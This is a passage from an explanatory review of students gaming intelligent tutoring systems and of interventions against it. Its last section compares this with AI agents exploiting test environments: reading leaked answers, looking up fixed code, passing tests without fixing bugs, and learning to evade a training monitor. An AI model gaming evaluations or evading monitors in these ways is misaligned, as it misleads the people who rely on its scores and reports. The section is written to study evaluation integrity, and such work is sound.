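In 2004 Baker and colleagues suggested two explanations for gaming, performance goals and learned helplessness. A student with performance goals cares more about doing well or looking good than about learning. Learned helplessness is the belief, usually acquired through repeated failure, that effort makes no difference. Performance goals were the more popular explanation and had some support from ordinary classrooms, where Arbreton had found in 1998 that students with such goals were more likely to ask the teacher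 for help before trying a problem themselves.

A year later, Baker, Roll and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* They gave 102 students aged about 12 to 14 a questionnaire before the scatterplot lesson. In one question, students chose the kind of problem they would like best, with options including problems "that aren't too hard, so I don't get many wrong" and problems that would teach them a lot. A detector then estimated how much each student gamed in the harmful way.

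The correlation between harmful gaming and performance goals was 0.00. Anxiety about the tutor or computers had almost no correlation with gaming either. Students with performance goals worked more slowly than other students (a median of 4.9 seconds per response versus 4.4 seconds) and made slightly fewer errors. They completed about as many steps and learned about as much as the others.

Baker and colleagues suggest that these students wanted to do well minute by minute, avoiding errors and keeping their skill bars rising. Gaming would defeat that aim in a Cognitive Tutor, because hints and wrong first answers lower the bars. It would suit a student who wanted to finish as many problems as possible, but the questionnaire may not have identified such students.

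In the 2008 article, Baker and colleagues tested a wider set of 13 hypotheses. They combined the 2005 data with questionnaires from another 108 Cognitive Tutor students and 323 ASSISTments students. The table shows the strongest correlations with gaming, followed by three weaker ones relevant to the original explanations.

| What the student reported | Tutor | Correlation with gaming |
|---|---|---|
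| Being good at mathematics | ASSISTments | −0.26 |
| Trying to finish whatever they begin | Cognitive Tutor | −0.26 |
| Finding many problems frustratingly hard | ASSISTments | 0.23 |
| Liking mathematics class | ASSISTments | −0.21 |
| Liking computers | Cognitive Tutor | −0.20 |
| Believing that hard work leads to success in mathematics | ASSISTments | −0.12 |
| Aiming to get through as many problems as possible | ASSISTments | 0.10 |
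| Fear of doing poorly on a new problem | Cognitive Tutor | −0.04 |

Even a correlation of 0.26 accounts for less than 7 per cent of the differences in gaming between students. The three questionnaires had more than 40 questions in total, and answers to nine correlated significantly with gaming. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of these relationships are probably real, but weak. Baker and colleagues concluded that gaming goes with disliking the subject, lacking the drive to finish things and feeling frustrated. They found no good evidence that it goes with performance goals. The question about hard work comes closest to testing learned helplessness, and its correlation with gaming was weak.

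Some of these results can be interpreted in other ways. The researchers counted "I am good at math" as a question about liking mathematics, but it is at least as much about ability, and the frequent gamers of 2004 had very low pre-test scores. The ASSISTments students answered at the end of the school year, so their frustration might be a result of gaming, since students who have clicked past the explanations all year will find the problems hard.

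The researchers also asked 18 teachers who used ASSISTments to choose the top three reasons students game the system. Twelve chose frustration, eleven chose lack of drive and nine chose performance goals. None chose dislike of the tutor, and nine rejected it outright as a reason. The teachers may have been reluctant to blame the software because one of its creators, whom they knew personally, ran the survey.

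Motives may still matter even though the correlations are weak, because short questionnaires measure motivation imprecisely and detectors measure gaming imprecisely. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variation was noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Questions about a student's general attitudes also can't capture a bad mood that lasts ten minutes.

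Differences between lessons can also hide a link between gaming and motivation. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Dang and Koedinger in which students' raw gaming rates did not correlate with motivation, but rates adjusted for the section of the curriculum correlated strongly. Such differences might help explain the weak ASSISTments results, which cover a whole year of varied problems. They can't explain the 2005 results, because those students all used the same lesson.

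### Comparing lessons with students

Another approach is to compare how much gaming varies between students with how much it varies between lessons. Baker, Corbett and colleagues made this comparison for two Cognitive Tutors in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, using detectors to estimate how much each student gamed in each lesson. In the middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55 per cent of the variance in gaming, while the student explained 16 per cent. According to Huang and colleagues, the average gaming rate was above 20 per cent in nearly a third of these lessons and reached 40 per cent in three of them.

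The result was much closer for the algebra tutor, where lesson and student each explained 18 per cent of the variation in gaming. But the lesson model had only 21 parameters, one per lesson, while the student model had 58. Baker and colleagues therefore call the lesson the better predictor, since a model with more parameters can fit more of the random variation.

If all 58 students had used all 21 lessons, giving 1,218 combinations of student and lesson, the standard correction for the number of parameters would put the lesson's share of the variance at about 17 per cent and the student's at about 14 per cent. If the average student had used only half the lessons, the shares would be about 15 and 10 per cent. The lesson still explains more than the student, but not by the margin seen in the middle-school tutor. The student and the lesson together leave most of the variance in the algebra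 tutor unexplained. Some of it is noise, and some probably comes from particular combinations, such as a student who games only in the lesson on fractions.

The share of gaming attributed to the lesson may also include detector errors. If a detector misclassifies honest trial and error on menus as gaming, as the expert patterns apparently did in Huang and colleagues' algebra tutor, lessons with many menus will seem to cause gaming. These errors affect the share attributed to the student less when all students do the same lessons.

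### What the heavily gamed lessons had in common

If lessons matter, the next question is why students game some more than others. For a study published in 2009, a six-person team that included tutor designers and a mathematics teacher listed 79 ways in which Cognitive Tutor lessons can differ. The list includes the difficulty of the material, the reading level of the hints, the clarity of the toolbar icons and the share of problems with a story. Human coders and automated analysis then described the algebra lessons in these terms.

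To measure how much students gamed in each lesson, the researchers labelled a sample of text replays by hand, trained detectors on the labels and applied the detectors to about 1.2 million logged actions. The 79 features were too many to analyse together, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine features that tended to occur together into six factors. One factor was significantly associated with gaming and explained 29 per cent of its variance between lessons.

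Baker and colleagues interpret this factor mainly as a lack of clarity. Lessons that scored high on it tended to have toolbar icons with no obvious meaning, hints about abstract principles, and hints that did not improve later performance. These lessons also used the same number for different quantities. In the balloon problem, for example, if a balloon started at 90 feet and rose at 90 feet per minute, a student would not know which 90 a hint referred to. These lessons also had less text meant only to add interest.

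Two other features improved the prediction beyond the clarity factor. Students gamed more when the lesson did not make clear where to begin, and less in equation-solver lessons, where they work on bare equations without a story. Together, the three explained 56 per cent of the variance in gaming.

Lessons in which more of the final hints told the student what to do had somewhat more gaming, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Hints such as "try a larger number" were associated with less gaming, even though they should help a student who is guessing. If that pattern is real, students may game less when the help is useful, even if it also makes guessing easier.

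#### How far to trust the 56 per cent

The 56 per cent figure describes differences between the average gaming rates of whole lessons. In the algebra tutor, the lesson explained only 18 per cent of the variance in gaming across students and lessons. If that share applies here, the three predictors account for 56 per cent of 18 per cent, or about a tenth of the total. The questionnaire studies tried to explain differences between students, so their percentages are shares of a different variance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless repeat the common comparison that lesson features explain more than five times as much of the variance as student traits such as interest in mathematics.

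A bigger problem is that the study had 79 candidate features and only about 21 lessons. Even if none of the features were related to gaming, about four should pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance, and about eight should pass a 10 per cent test. In the study, three passed the first and nine passed the second. Taken one at a time, the features therefore did no better than random numbers.

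The equation-solver result was the strongest of the three (p ≈ 0.009). With 79 unrelated features, chance would produce at least one result that strong about half the time. The clarity factor (p = 0.01) is better evidence because the researchers tested only six factors. With six, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 6 per cent of the time.

Much of the combined figure of 56 per cent could be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that the best of six random factors, combined with the best two of 79 random features, would typically explain about half the variance between 21 lessons. The 56 per cent measures how well the model fits the lessons used to build it, and the model could be far less accurate on new lessons.

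A single lesson can have a large effect on these results. Students appeared to game less in lessons whose hints referred to a part of the screen that did not exist. But this flaw was common in only one lesson, which students happened to game rarely, and Baker and colleagues dismiss the result as a probable statistical artefact. The other features' links to gaming are not so obviously implausible, but they rest on the same small set of lessons.

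The published article also wrongly reported that students gamed significantly more in lessons without story problems. In an *Erratum*, Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues attribute this result to an analysis mistake. Among lessons with some story text, those with less text did have more gaming. But students gamed less in lessons with no story text than this trend would predict. The researchers suggest that story text may reduce gaming only above a certain amount, or that something else about equation-solver lessons discourages gaming.

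There is independent evidence that equation-solver lessons are different. Students spent 4.4 per cent of their time off task in these lessons, compared with 14.1 per cent in others, and the difference remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The comparison can't identify the cause because these lessons differ from the rest in topic, interface and the kind of work they require.

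The same objection applies to the whole study, because nobody assigned students to clear or unclear versions of a lesson. Abstract hints may be more common in advanced topics, and students may game there because they lack the earlier mathematics. Average error rate, one of the 79 features, was not significantly associated with gaming, which counts against a simple explanation based on difficulty. But with 21 lessons, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

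#### The follow-up experiment

The researchers planned to settle the matter by redesigning a lesson. Baker, in *Closing the Loop*, describes an experiment at Hopewell High School in the 2010–2011 school year, using a heavily gamed algebra lesson on systems of equations. The plan was to assign students at random to one of three versions:

- the original lesson
- a clearer version, with a giant arrow to guide students through the interface and fewer wholly abstract hints
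- the clearer version with extra story text to make the problems more interesting

Observers would record gaming, boredom and confusion, and students would take tests before and after the lesson. Baker expected the clearer versions to reduce gaming by making students less bored and confused. He also planned to check whether story text made it harder for students to apply what they learned in other contexts, as other research on concrete stories had suggested.

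In his 2011 retrospective, Baker described the earlier study as exploratory and said that the experiment was under way. The project's summary lists a spring 2011 data set, with the number of students still marked "TBD", but gives no results. No results appear to have been published, so the best-known evidence that unclear lessons cause gaming is still a correlation.

Some other comparisons suggest that changing the software can change how much students game. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Richey and colleagues in which less gaming statistically accounted for the whole learning benefit of an educational game. But a game differs from a tutor in many ways, so the study did not test whether clearer hints or a better toolbar would reduce gaming.

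### A physics tutor with the opposite result

Muldner, Burleson and colleagues (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system*. They studied six college physics classes that used a tutor called Andes for homework and test preparation, and found that the student was a better predictor of gaming than the problem. According to Huang and colleagues, the student explained 50 per cent of the variance and the problem 19 per cent. The result surprised the researchers, so they repeated the analysis on high-school students using the algebra Cognitive Tutor, and got the same answer.

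Given that second analysis, the disagreement between the studies can't be due entirely to college students being different from schoolchildren, or to physics homework being different from a mathematics lesson. The studies also differ in several other ways, and the published figures don't show how much each difference matters.

Muldner and colleagues compared the influence of students on gaming with that of individual problems, while Baker's group compared it with that of whole lessons. A lesson's average covers many problems, so random variation affects it less. Muldner and colleagues also detected gaming with rules they wrote themselves, whereas Baker's group trained models on human labels. Some of those models used features of the interface, such as menus, and a detector that does so will tend to find larger differences between lessons.

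The result also depends on how much students and lessons vary. Suppose the standard deviation of average gaming rates is 5 percentage points across students and 8 across lessons. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if nothing else matters, lessons explain 64 / (64 + 25), or 72 per cent, of the variance. Now suppose the publisher makes the lessons more alike, reducing their standard deviation to 3 points. Lessons then explain 9 / (9 + 25), or 26 per cent, and students explain 74 per cent, even though the students differ as much as before.

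The finding that the lesson explains 55 per cent of the variance in gaming applies to the lessons and students studied, not to gaming in general. Some of the 35 middle-school lessons had extremely high rates of gaming, which left plenty of variance for the lesson to explain. The lesson might explain much less in a set of physics problems that share an interface. Similarly, the share of AI agents' exploitation that seems to come from the model will depend on which models and tasks an evaluator compares.

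Students may also have stable tendencies to game that show only in certain lessons. Baker and colleagues note that students game on the steps they personally find difficult. A badly explained step is difficult for more students, but a student who already knows the material can get past it without help. In that case, gaming comes from the combination of student and step, which separate percentages for student and lesson don't capture.

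Guessing may be a reasonable response to some steps. Huang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Roll and colleagues, which found that on steps where students had little prior knowledge, repeatedly trying answers without help was associated with better learning than asking for hints. If the hints are too abstract to understand, a student may learn more from seeing which answers the tutor rejects.

### What students say while they game

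Questionnaires and logs do not show what students are thinking when they game. Zhang and colleagues made a rare attempt to find out by asking ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry tutor. The researchers divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and labelled 39 of them as gaming.

Students said an average of 105 words in a gaming clip and 74 in other clips. Some of this gap arose because the more talkative students gamed more. After allowing for how much each student usually talked, the researchers found that students used 18 per cent more words when gaming. They also coded what students said:

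| What the student did aloud | Gaming clips | Other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Processed information, such as reading a hint | 46% | 24% |
| Planned how to solve the problem | 21% | 27% |
| Described an action just taken or about to be taken | 46% | 51% |
| Noticed an error | 26% | 19% |

The order of these remarks differed too. When students were gaming, they more often went straight from processing information to an action, while at other times they more often planned first. One student read a hint about molecular weight aloud, wondered what it meant and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here."

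Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as a misdirected form of self-regulated learning, in which students set goals, make plans, carry them out and correct mistakes. On this view, a student who games is still managing their own work, but reacts to the tutor's feedback instead of planning ahead. Telling such a student to try harder would not address the lack of planning. The researchers recommend that tutors help students plan.

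The data support only part of this account. The difference in processing information is fairly clear, with odds about 3.5 times as high in gaming clips (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 10). But the published intervals for planning (0.54 to 0.55) and noticing errors (1.42 to 1.43) are far too narrow for 117 clips. A simple calculation from the percentages gives roughly 0.3 to 1.8 for planning and 0.6 to 3.6 for noticing errors. Both intervals include an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because clips from the same student are not independent.

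The measures are also somewhat circular. Coders look for hint requests and repeated wrong answers when they label a clip as gaming, and both give students more to say, because they have hints to read aloud and errors to notice. The extra words may therefore reflect what was on the screen more than how hard the student was thinking.

Still, some students in the recordings read the hints, puzzled over them and were gaming by the coders' standards, which shows that gaming does not have to be mindless. The study can't show how often this is true of schoolchildren, because its participants were ten paid adult volunteers with no class to keep up with. A third of their clips involved gaming, which is high compared with many classroom studies, although Zhang and colleagues report similar rates for other tutors of this design. The study also did not test motives such as dislike of chemistry or a wish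 to finish early, so it gives a better account of how these students gamed than of why.

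## What happens when designers try to stop gaming

Designers began trying to stop gaming well before researchers agreed on why students do it. They have slowed down hints, shown students a record of their own behaviour, made the tutor react when it detected gaming, and replaced ordinary lessons with games. Some of these changes reduced gaming, but several of the researchers did not test whether the students also learned more.

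### Slowing down the hints

The simplest change is to make students wait between hints. *Using Information Visualization to Promote Students’ Reflection on “Gaming the System”* (Xia, Asano and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example in which the tutor imposed a two-second delay. The student in the balloon and blimp log, who clicked from the first hint to the fourth in three seconds, would then have needed at least six. A student who reads each hint would hardly notice the delay.

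But a delay on hints doesn't stop guessing. Some designers also had the tutor offer help automatically after repeated errors, to reach students who were stuck but didn't ask. Students then made repeated errors on purpose to get the help.

By 2005 Cognitive Tutors were delaying the bottom-out hint, but Murray and VanLehn (2005), in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, knew of no research on whether this improved learning. They tested a longer delay with 60 students using a calculus tutor. They asked 27 randomly chosen students not to request help unless they really needed it, and warned them of a "substantial delay". The tutor then took ten seconds to answer each of their requests. The other 33 received no warning and got their hints at once.

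The discouraged students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times in the other group. Overall learning gains did not differ significantly between the groups. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, those who faced the delay gained 4.9 points on a 28-point test and the others gained 1.8 (p = 0.099). With only 14 of these students in each group, this is weak evidence that delays help low-scoring students. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the warnings.

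In both groups, students who asked for more help scored lower on the post-test, after adjusting for pre-test scores. Murray and VanLehn took this as support for discouraging requests, but weaker students may simply need more help. If the whole association were causal, their published figures imply that the drop in requests should have raised post-test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. A study of 60 students would usually miss an effect of that size, so the experiment does not settle whether discouraging requests helps students learn.

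A few students also found a way round the delay. When a student selected a new step or made an error, the calculus tutor offered help without being asked about half the time. Students could select a step, cancel it and select it again until help appeared. At those odds, this takes two selections on average, which is much quicker than waiting ten seconds.

Delays also remove evidence that detectors rely on, as happened when the Cognitive Tutor's publisher slowed down its hints. A student who has learned to wait and then copy the last hint leaves a log that looks like a patient student's.

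### Showing students a record of their behaviour

Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, argued that students who game will adapt to restrictions, starting an arms race with the designers, and that everybody else has to put up with the restrictions too. They estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of ASSISTments students gamed, so a restriction on the whole class would mostly affect students who did not.

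Their alternative kept the tutor's hints and feedback unchanged and added a chart to the screen. The chart showed each action as a coloured dot on a timeline, green for a correct answer, yellow for a hint, and red for an error or a bottom-out hint. Guessing appeared as a tight run of red dots, and hint abuse as a run of yellow dots followed by a red and then a green. The researchers hoped students would game less if they knew a teacher might look at the chart at any moment. Nine of the ten teachers they surveyed thought the chart would help them judge how their students were doing.

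They also wrote two pop-up messages, one about guessing and one about hints. A student became eligible for the first after three wrong answers in a row on each of three steps, and for the second after opening the bottom-out hint on three steps. Completing a problem without doing this lowered the student's count by one.

Most students seemed to ignore the messages. After 88 per cent of the 1,664 warnings about hints, the student next asked for another hint. After 92 per cent of the 2,262 warnings about guessing, the student next entered another answer, and 55 per cent of those answers were wrong. However, some of these students may have been working honestly. The rules did not consider speed, so they also caught struggling students, who could reasonably ask for another hint or try again.

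The researchers tested the chart and the messages together by turning both on partway through for some classes and off for others. The table shows the average daily gaming score, calculated with the same rules that triggered the messages.

| Change | Students | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and messages turned on | 57 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Chart and messages turned off | 70 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 78% |

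Gaming fell in both groups. Walonoski and Heffernan point to the larger absolute drop where they had turned the features on (p = 0.08 for the difference), and suggest that the other students had already learned not to game. But relative to its starting level, gaming fell slightly more where they had turned the features off. Something unrelated, such as different problems or shorter sessions, could have reduced gaming in both groups. They had also planned to study some classes with the chart alone, but none of those sessions lasted the 20 minutes required for the analysis, so they could not estimate the chart's effect separately. They also did not measure learning.

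Forbes-Summers (2010), a later student at the same university, built a smaller version of the chart, called the Effort Bar. *Trying to Reduce Gaming Behavior by Students in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* compares logs from six ASSISTments classes before and after he activated it. Across all the data, students gamed on a smaller share of problems once the bar was on the screen. They also seemed to learn faster, with the estimated chance of learning a skill at each opportunity (T in knowledge tracing) more than ten percentage points higher.

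Both results disappeared when he compared the same students across the two periods. The share of problems gamed did not change reliably among students who had completed at least ten problems. The estimated chance of learning rose by only 1.2 points (p = 0.85) among those who had answered at least 20. The apparent improvement in the full data may have appeared because different students were active in the two periods. Forbes-Summers suggests that more data might reveal an effect, but his matched comparison gives little reason to expect a large one.

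Xia and colleagues tried to persuade students to stop gaming instead of watching them. They studied a university programming course whose online exercises allowed unlimited attempts and showed how many options in a multiple-choice answer were correct. All 16 students they interviewed admitted to gaming some of these questions. Ten said they did it when busy, and eight when a problem was hard and they wanted to keep up.

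The researchers designed three displays to address these reasons and randomly assigned each student to one or none of them. The display appeared each time a student submitted an answer to either of the last two questions of the course. The table shows how many students gamed the final question.

| Display | Students | Share who gamed | Compared with no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 23% | |
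| How good and struggling students had divided their time between solving and revising | 37 | 8% | p = 0.07 |
| How many attempts other students had needed | 44 | 7% | p = 0.04 |
| How the topic connected with other topics | 38 | 16% | Not significant |

The best result is three students out of 44 compared with nine out of 39. The researchers made several comparisons over two questions, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for that. They did not test whether students learned more. The display about connected topics received the highest average ratings for making students reflect on gaming, but it had the least effect on their behavior. Only 11 or 12 students rated each display, so this may be chance, but it is a reason to be wary of judging such displays by what students say about them.

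### An animated dog that gave extra work

Baker, Corbett and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006). They added an animated dog called Scooter to the tutor and connected it to their detector, the latent response model. Scooter looked pleased when a student was working properly and displeased when the detector found gaming. When students gamed, it also gave them extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

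The extra exercises can reduce what students gain by gaming, because those who click past a difficult step may have to return to the same material. The exercises also give students a second chance to learn it, so they could help even those who keep gaming.

Classroom observers saw 33 per cent of students gaming in the group without Scooter and 18 per cent in the group with it (p = 0.07). Assuming about 50 students in each group, as these figures imply, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of about 32 percentage points to an increase of about 1. The result is promising but not statistically significant by the usual standard. Average learning did not differ between the groups, which gained 22 and 25 points from pre-test to post-test.

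In the most encouraging result, the students who received the most extra exercises gained 46 points, while heavy gamers in the group without Scooter gained only 20. But the extra exercises weren't assigned at random. They depended on how students behaved while Scooter was reacting to them, whereas the researchers chose the comparison students by how much they gamed without Scooter. The two sets of students may have differed in other ways that affected their learning.

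The overall averages also make the 46-point gain hard to interpret. Suppose the students with the most exercises made up a quarter of the Scooter group. For the whole group to average 25 points, the other three-quarters must have gained an average of only 18. The exercises may have helped the students who most needed them, or those students may have gained more mainly because they started with more to learn.

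The experiment's reduction in gaming had a p-value of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and its learning gain was for a selected subgroup of students. Some later papers overstate both results, saying that the experiment significantly reduced gaming and improved learning compared with a control group. Forbes-Summers accepts the learning gain but finds it unsurprising, because the students who gained had to do extra work. He argues that a better test would show a gain from preventing gaming itself. His objection matters more to researchers studying why students learned than to teachers who only want them to learn.

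### Learning to fool the detector

Scooter's designers had human observers count the gaming, although every student's tutor already ran a gaming detector. The detector would have been a poor measure of Scooter's success because it also triggered Scooter's reactions. Students therefore had a reason to avoid setting it off, and its count would fall whether they worked honestly or gamed in a way it could not detect.

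Suppose students game on 10 per cent of their actions and the detector catches half of these, so it reports 5 per cent. If they switch to methods it catches only a quarter of the time, it will report 2.5 per cent. Gaming will appear to have halved even though students game as often as before. Human observers are less exposed to this problem because evading the detector doesn't hide gaming from a person watching the screen. But observers can presumably also see whether the student has Scooter, which might influence their judgement.

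A detector can also be a misleading outcome measure when nobody is trying to fool it, as Huang and colleagues found with their redesigned algebra tutor. A penalty adds to this problem by giving students a reason to look for behaviour the detector misses.

Simpler rules are easier to get round. Under the rules that triggered the pop-up messages in ASSISTments, a student who had guessed through two steps could complete one problem properly, bring the count down to one, and guess through another step without reaching the limit of three. A student who kept alternating in this way would never see the message. Forbes-Summers built a more careful detector that did not count rapid hint requests as gaming if the student then paused over the bottom-out hint, since the student might be studying it as a worked example. This protects honest students, but the detector also misses anyone who clicks through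 the hints, waits a while without studying, and then copies the answer.

Students don't have the detector's code, so they would have to work out its rules from how the tutor reacts. A quick, visible reaction makes this easier. If Scooter's expression changes soon after an action, a student who wants to game can try different speeds and see which ones keep the dog looking happy. A weekly report to the teacher gives the student much less information, but the student goes uncorrected until the teacher reads it. Developers who penalised an AI agent during training whenever a monitor flagged its transcript would run a similar risk, because the training would favour both honest work and exploitation that the monitor missed.

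It is unclear how often students do this. The best-documented workarounds (deliberate errors and cancelled steps) were ways to get help that did not require fooling a detector. They do show that some students will look for a new way to get help when the old one becomes slower.

The other drawback of tying a penalty to a detector is that false alarms penalize honest students, and the harm depends on the penalty. If the penalty is another exercise on the same step, a student who struggled with it might benefit, and otherwise loses only a few minutes. The same student gains nothing from a dog that looks annoyed, and could reasonably conclude that asking for help is wrong.

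### Holding back help until the end

A designer can avoid detectors by removing the features that students exploit. In ASSISTments, for example, a teacher can put a problem set into a test mode that accepts one answer per question and gives no hints or feedback until the student has finished the set. The student then sees which answers were right and can go back to the problems and request hints. This mode prevents students from guessing until the tutor accepts an answer, but an honest student may repeat the same misunderstanding through the whole set.

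*The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with the usual immediate help, using data from a randomised trial in ten American schools. Seventh-grade students worked on algebra in nine half-hour sessions. A later, fuller analysis by the same group added the trial's two algebra games. Many students dropped out during the COVID-19 pandemic, leaving 1,976 for that analysis: 402 with immediate help, 385 with delayed help, 817 with the game From Here to There! and 372 with the game DragonBox.

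The researchers wanted to know which version was best for students who tend to game. They could not identify the gamers in every group by observation, because students without hints had no chance to abuse them. For students with immediate help, they estimated each student's tendency to game by combining the results of Paquette and colleagues' 13 patterns with information collected before the lessons, such as test scores and attitudes to mathematics. They then used the relationships between that earlier information and gaming to estimate how much each student in the other groups would have gamed with immediate help, allowing for uncertainty.

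They measured learning with a separate algebra test of ten multiple-choice questions. For each alternative to immediate help, the model gives an effect that depends on the student's estimated tendency to game, α:

effect on the test score = average effect + interaction × α

The average student has an α of 0. A student with an α of 1 has about 2.7 times the average student's odds of gaming in any 20-second stretch of work, and only about 5 per cent of students have a higher α. For delayed help, the average effect is −0.10 standard deviations and the interaction is 0.10, so the estimated effect at an α of 1 is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. The table applies the same formula to each alternative. The ranges are rough 95 per cent intervals, calculated as if the errors in the average effect and the interaction were independent.

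| Compared with immediate help | Seldom games (α = −1) | Average (α = 0) | Games a lot (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed help | −0.20 (−0.37 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00) | 0.00 (−0.17 to 0.17) |
| From Here to There! | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.07) |
| DragonBox | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.29) |

Delayed help probably made the average student learn less. It seems to have done less harm to students who were more prone to gaming, with a 90 per cent probability that the interaction is positive. But the estimated effect is a benefit only for the 5 per cent of students whose gaming tendency (α) is above 1. If tendencies follow a bell curve, the average α in that group is about 1.25. Even if a school could identify exactly these students and delay help only for them, their expected gain would be tiny, at about 0.03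 standard deviations.

It is also small compared with how far behind these students are. In the model, an increase of 1 in α is associated with a test score about half a standard deviation lower, after controlling for earlier test results. Delaying help would close little of that gap. Students who game a lot may have missed earlier mathematics or dislike the subject, and taking away hints does not change either.

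The group suggests withholding immediate help only while a student is gaming. This would spare most honest students, but it would bring back a penalty that depends on a detector. It would also deny help to some students who are badly stuck, and the group warns that the restriction could frustrate students and make them disengage.

### Replacing the lesson with a game

Before analysing the trial, the researchers predicted that students prone to gaming the system would do better with the algebra games than with ordinary problems. DragonBox probably helped students in general, with little sign that the benefit depended on their tendency to game. From Here to There! probably suited students better the less they tended to game, but the probability that this pattern is real is 91 per cent, which leaves considerable doubt.

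Both games let students move parts of an equation around the screen, solve problems in more than one way, and replay them. In DragonBox, students have to isolate a box containing a dragon, and numbers and algebraic symbols gradually replace the pictures. In From Here to There!, students have to turn one mathematical expression into another in as few steps as possible, and work out the scoring for themselves. The researchers suggest that the more abstract goals of From Here to There! frustrated the students who were likely to game. That would fit the earlier finding that students game more in unclear lessons, but the trial did not test this explanation, and nobody measured gaming inside either game.

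A 2021 study by Richey, Zhang and colleagues, *Gaming and confrustion explain learning advantages for a math digital learning game*, gives better evidence that a learning game can make students game the system less. It reanalysed an experiment with Decimal Point, a game for fifth- and sixth-grade students set in an amusement park. Characters guide the student through 24 small games about decimals, such as hitting gophers in order of the numbers they carry. The analysis covered 81 students who played the game and 93 who solved the same problems on a plain screen.

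Students who played the game scored higher on a test immediately afterwards and again a week later. A detector estimated the average probability of gaming during problem-solving at 14 per cent in the game and 27 per cent in the plain version. After each problem, students also had to choose an explanation of the answer from a list, and the probability of gaming during this step was 22 per cent in the game and 30 per cent in the plain version.

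These figures depend on the detector, which agreed with the human labels on the problem-solving steps less closely (a kappa of 0.50) than two coders agreed with each other (0.74). But the researchers trained it on equal numbers of clips from the two versions, so its training data covered both kinds of screen. Unlike Scooter's detector, it played no part in the lesson. It was built from the logs years later, so students had no reason or opportunity to learn how to avoid it.

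Students seem to have guessed their way through problems less often in the game, perhaps because the story and characters made them less eager to get the problems over with. Guessing was no harder in the game, since both versions told students immediately when an answer was wrong and required the right one before they could continue.

Richey and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether the drop in gaming explained the better test scores. Once they controlled for gaming during problem-solving, they no longer detected a difference in learning between the versions, either on the first test (p = 0.48) or a week later (p = 0.56). This is what we would expect if the game improved learning by reducing gaming. But the students determined how much they gamed, so the analysis can't establish cause, as the researchers acknowledge. Students who enjoy the game may concentrate better, which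 could both reduce gaming and raise scores. A stronger test would be to make guessing impossible in both versions and check whether students still learned more from the game.

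## How AI agents exploit their test environments, compared with students

AI agents can also complete a task without using the skill it is meant to test. Evaluators have found this mostly in programming and computer security, where agents can run their own code and often use the internet. The evidence concerns three separate issues: whether a benchmark's designers left an unintended route open, whether the people running the test opened another (for instance, by connecting the agent to a website that has the answers), and whether the agent used a route available to it.

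### Routes that people leave open

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported building a program to get the highest possible score on eight popular benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100 per cent, or very close to it, on six of the benchmarks. It scored about 98 per cent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

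A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an audit of ten benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack. The tool has a coding agent read a benchmark's code and find where the grader depends on something the examinee can influence. The agent checks these points for eight known classes of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in a real test.

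BenchJack came close to a perfect score on nine of the ten benchmarks and reported 219 separate flaws. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could read them. Others let the agent alter the grader or the results the grader relied on, and some gave full marks for trivial answers. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score.

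The Berkeley team told its program to look for exploits, so these audits show what an agent could do if it went after points by any available means, but not how often ordinary agents do so.

Evaluators can also add shortcuts that a test's designers did not plan. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, did this twice in its own tests. It ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. This also let agents reach later versions of the software, in which the bugs were already fixed. In a security test, CAISI accidentally left an answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

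Leaks like these can raise a score substantially. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that reportedly scored 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the stored history of the software it was supposed to fix. If it would have failed those tasks without copying, its score should have been about 61 per cent. CAISI's *Background* cites a similar finding by Scale AI, a company that evaluates models. Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to benchmark questions, and their performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

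### How often agents use them

In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, published a review of transcripts from the centre's past tests. They used a language model to search for runs in which an agent had succeeded in an unintended way, and people then checked each case it flagged. The figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of runs |
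|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
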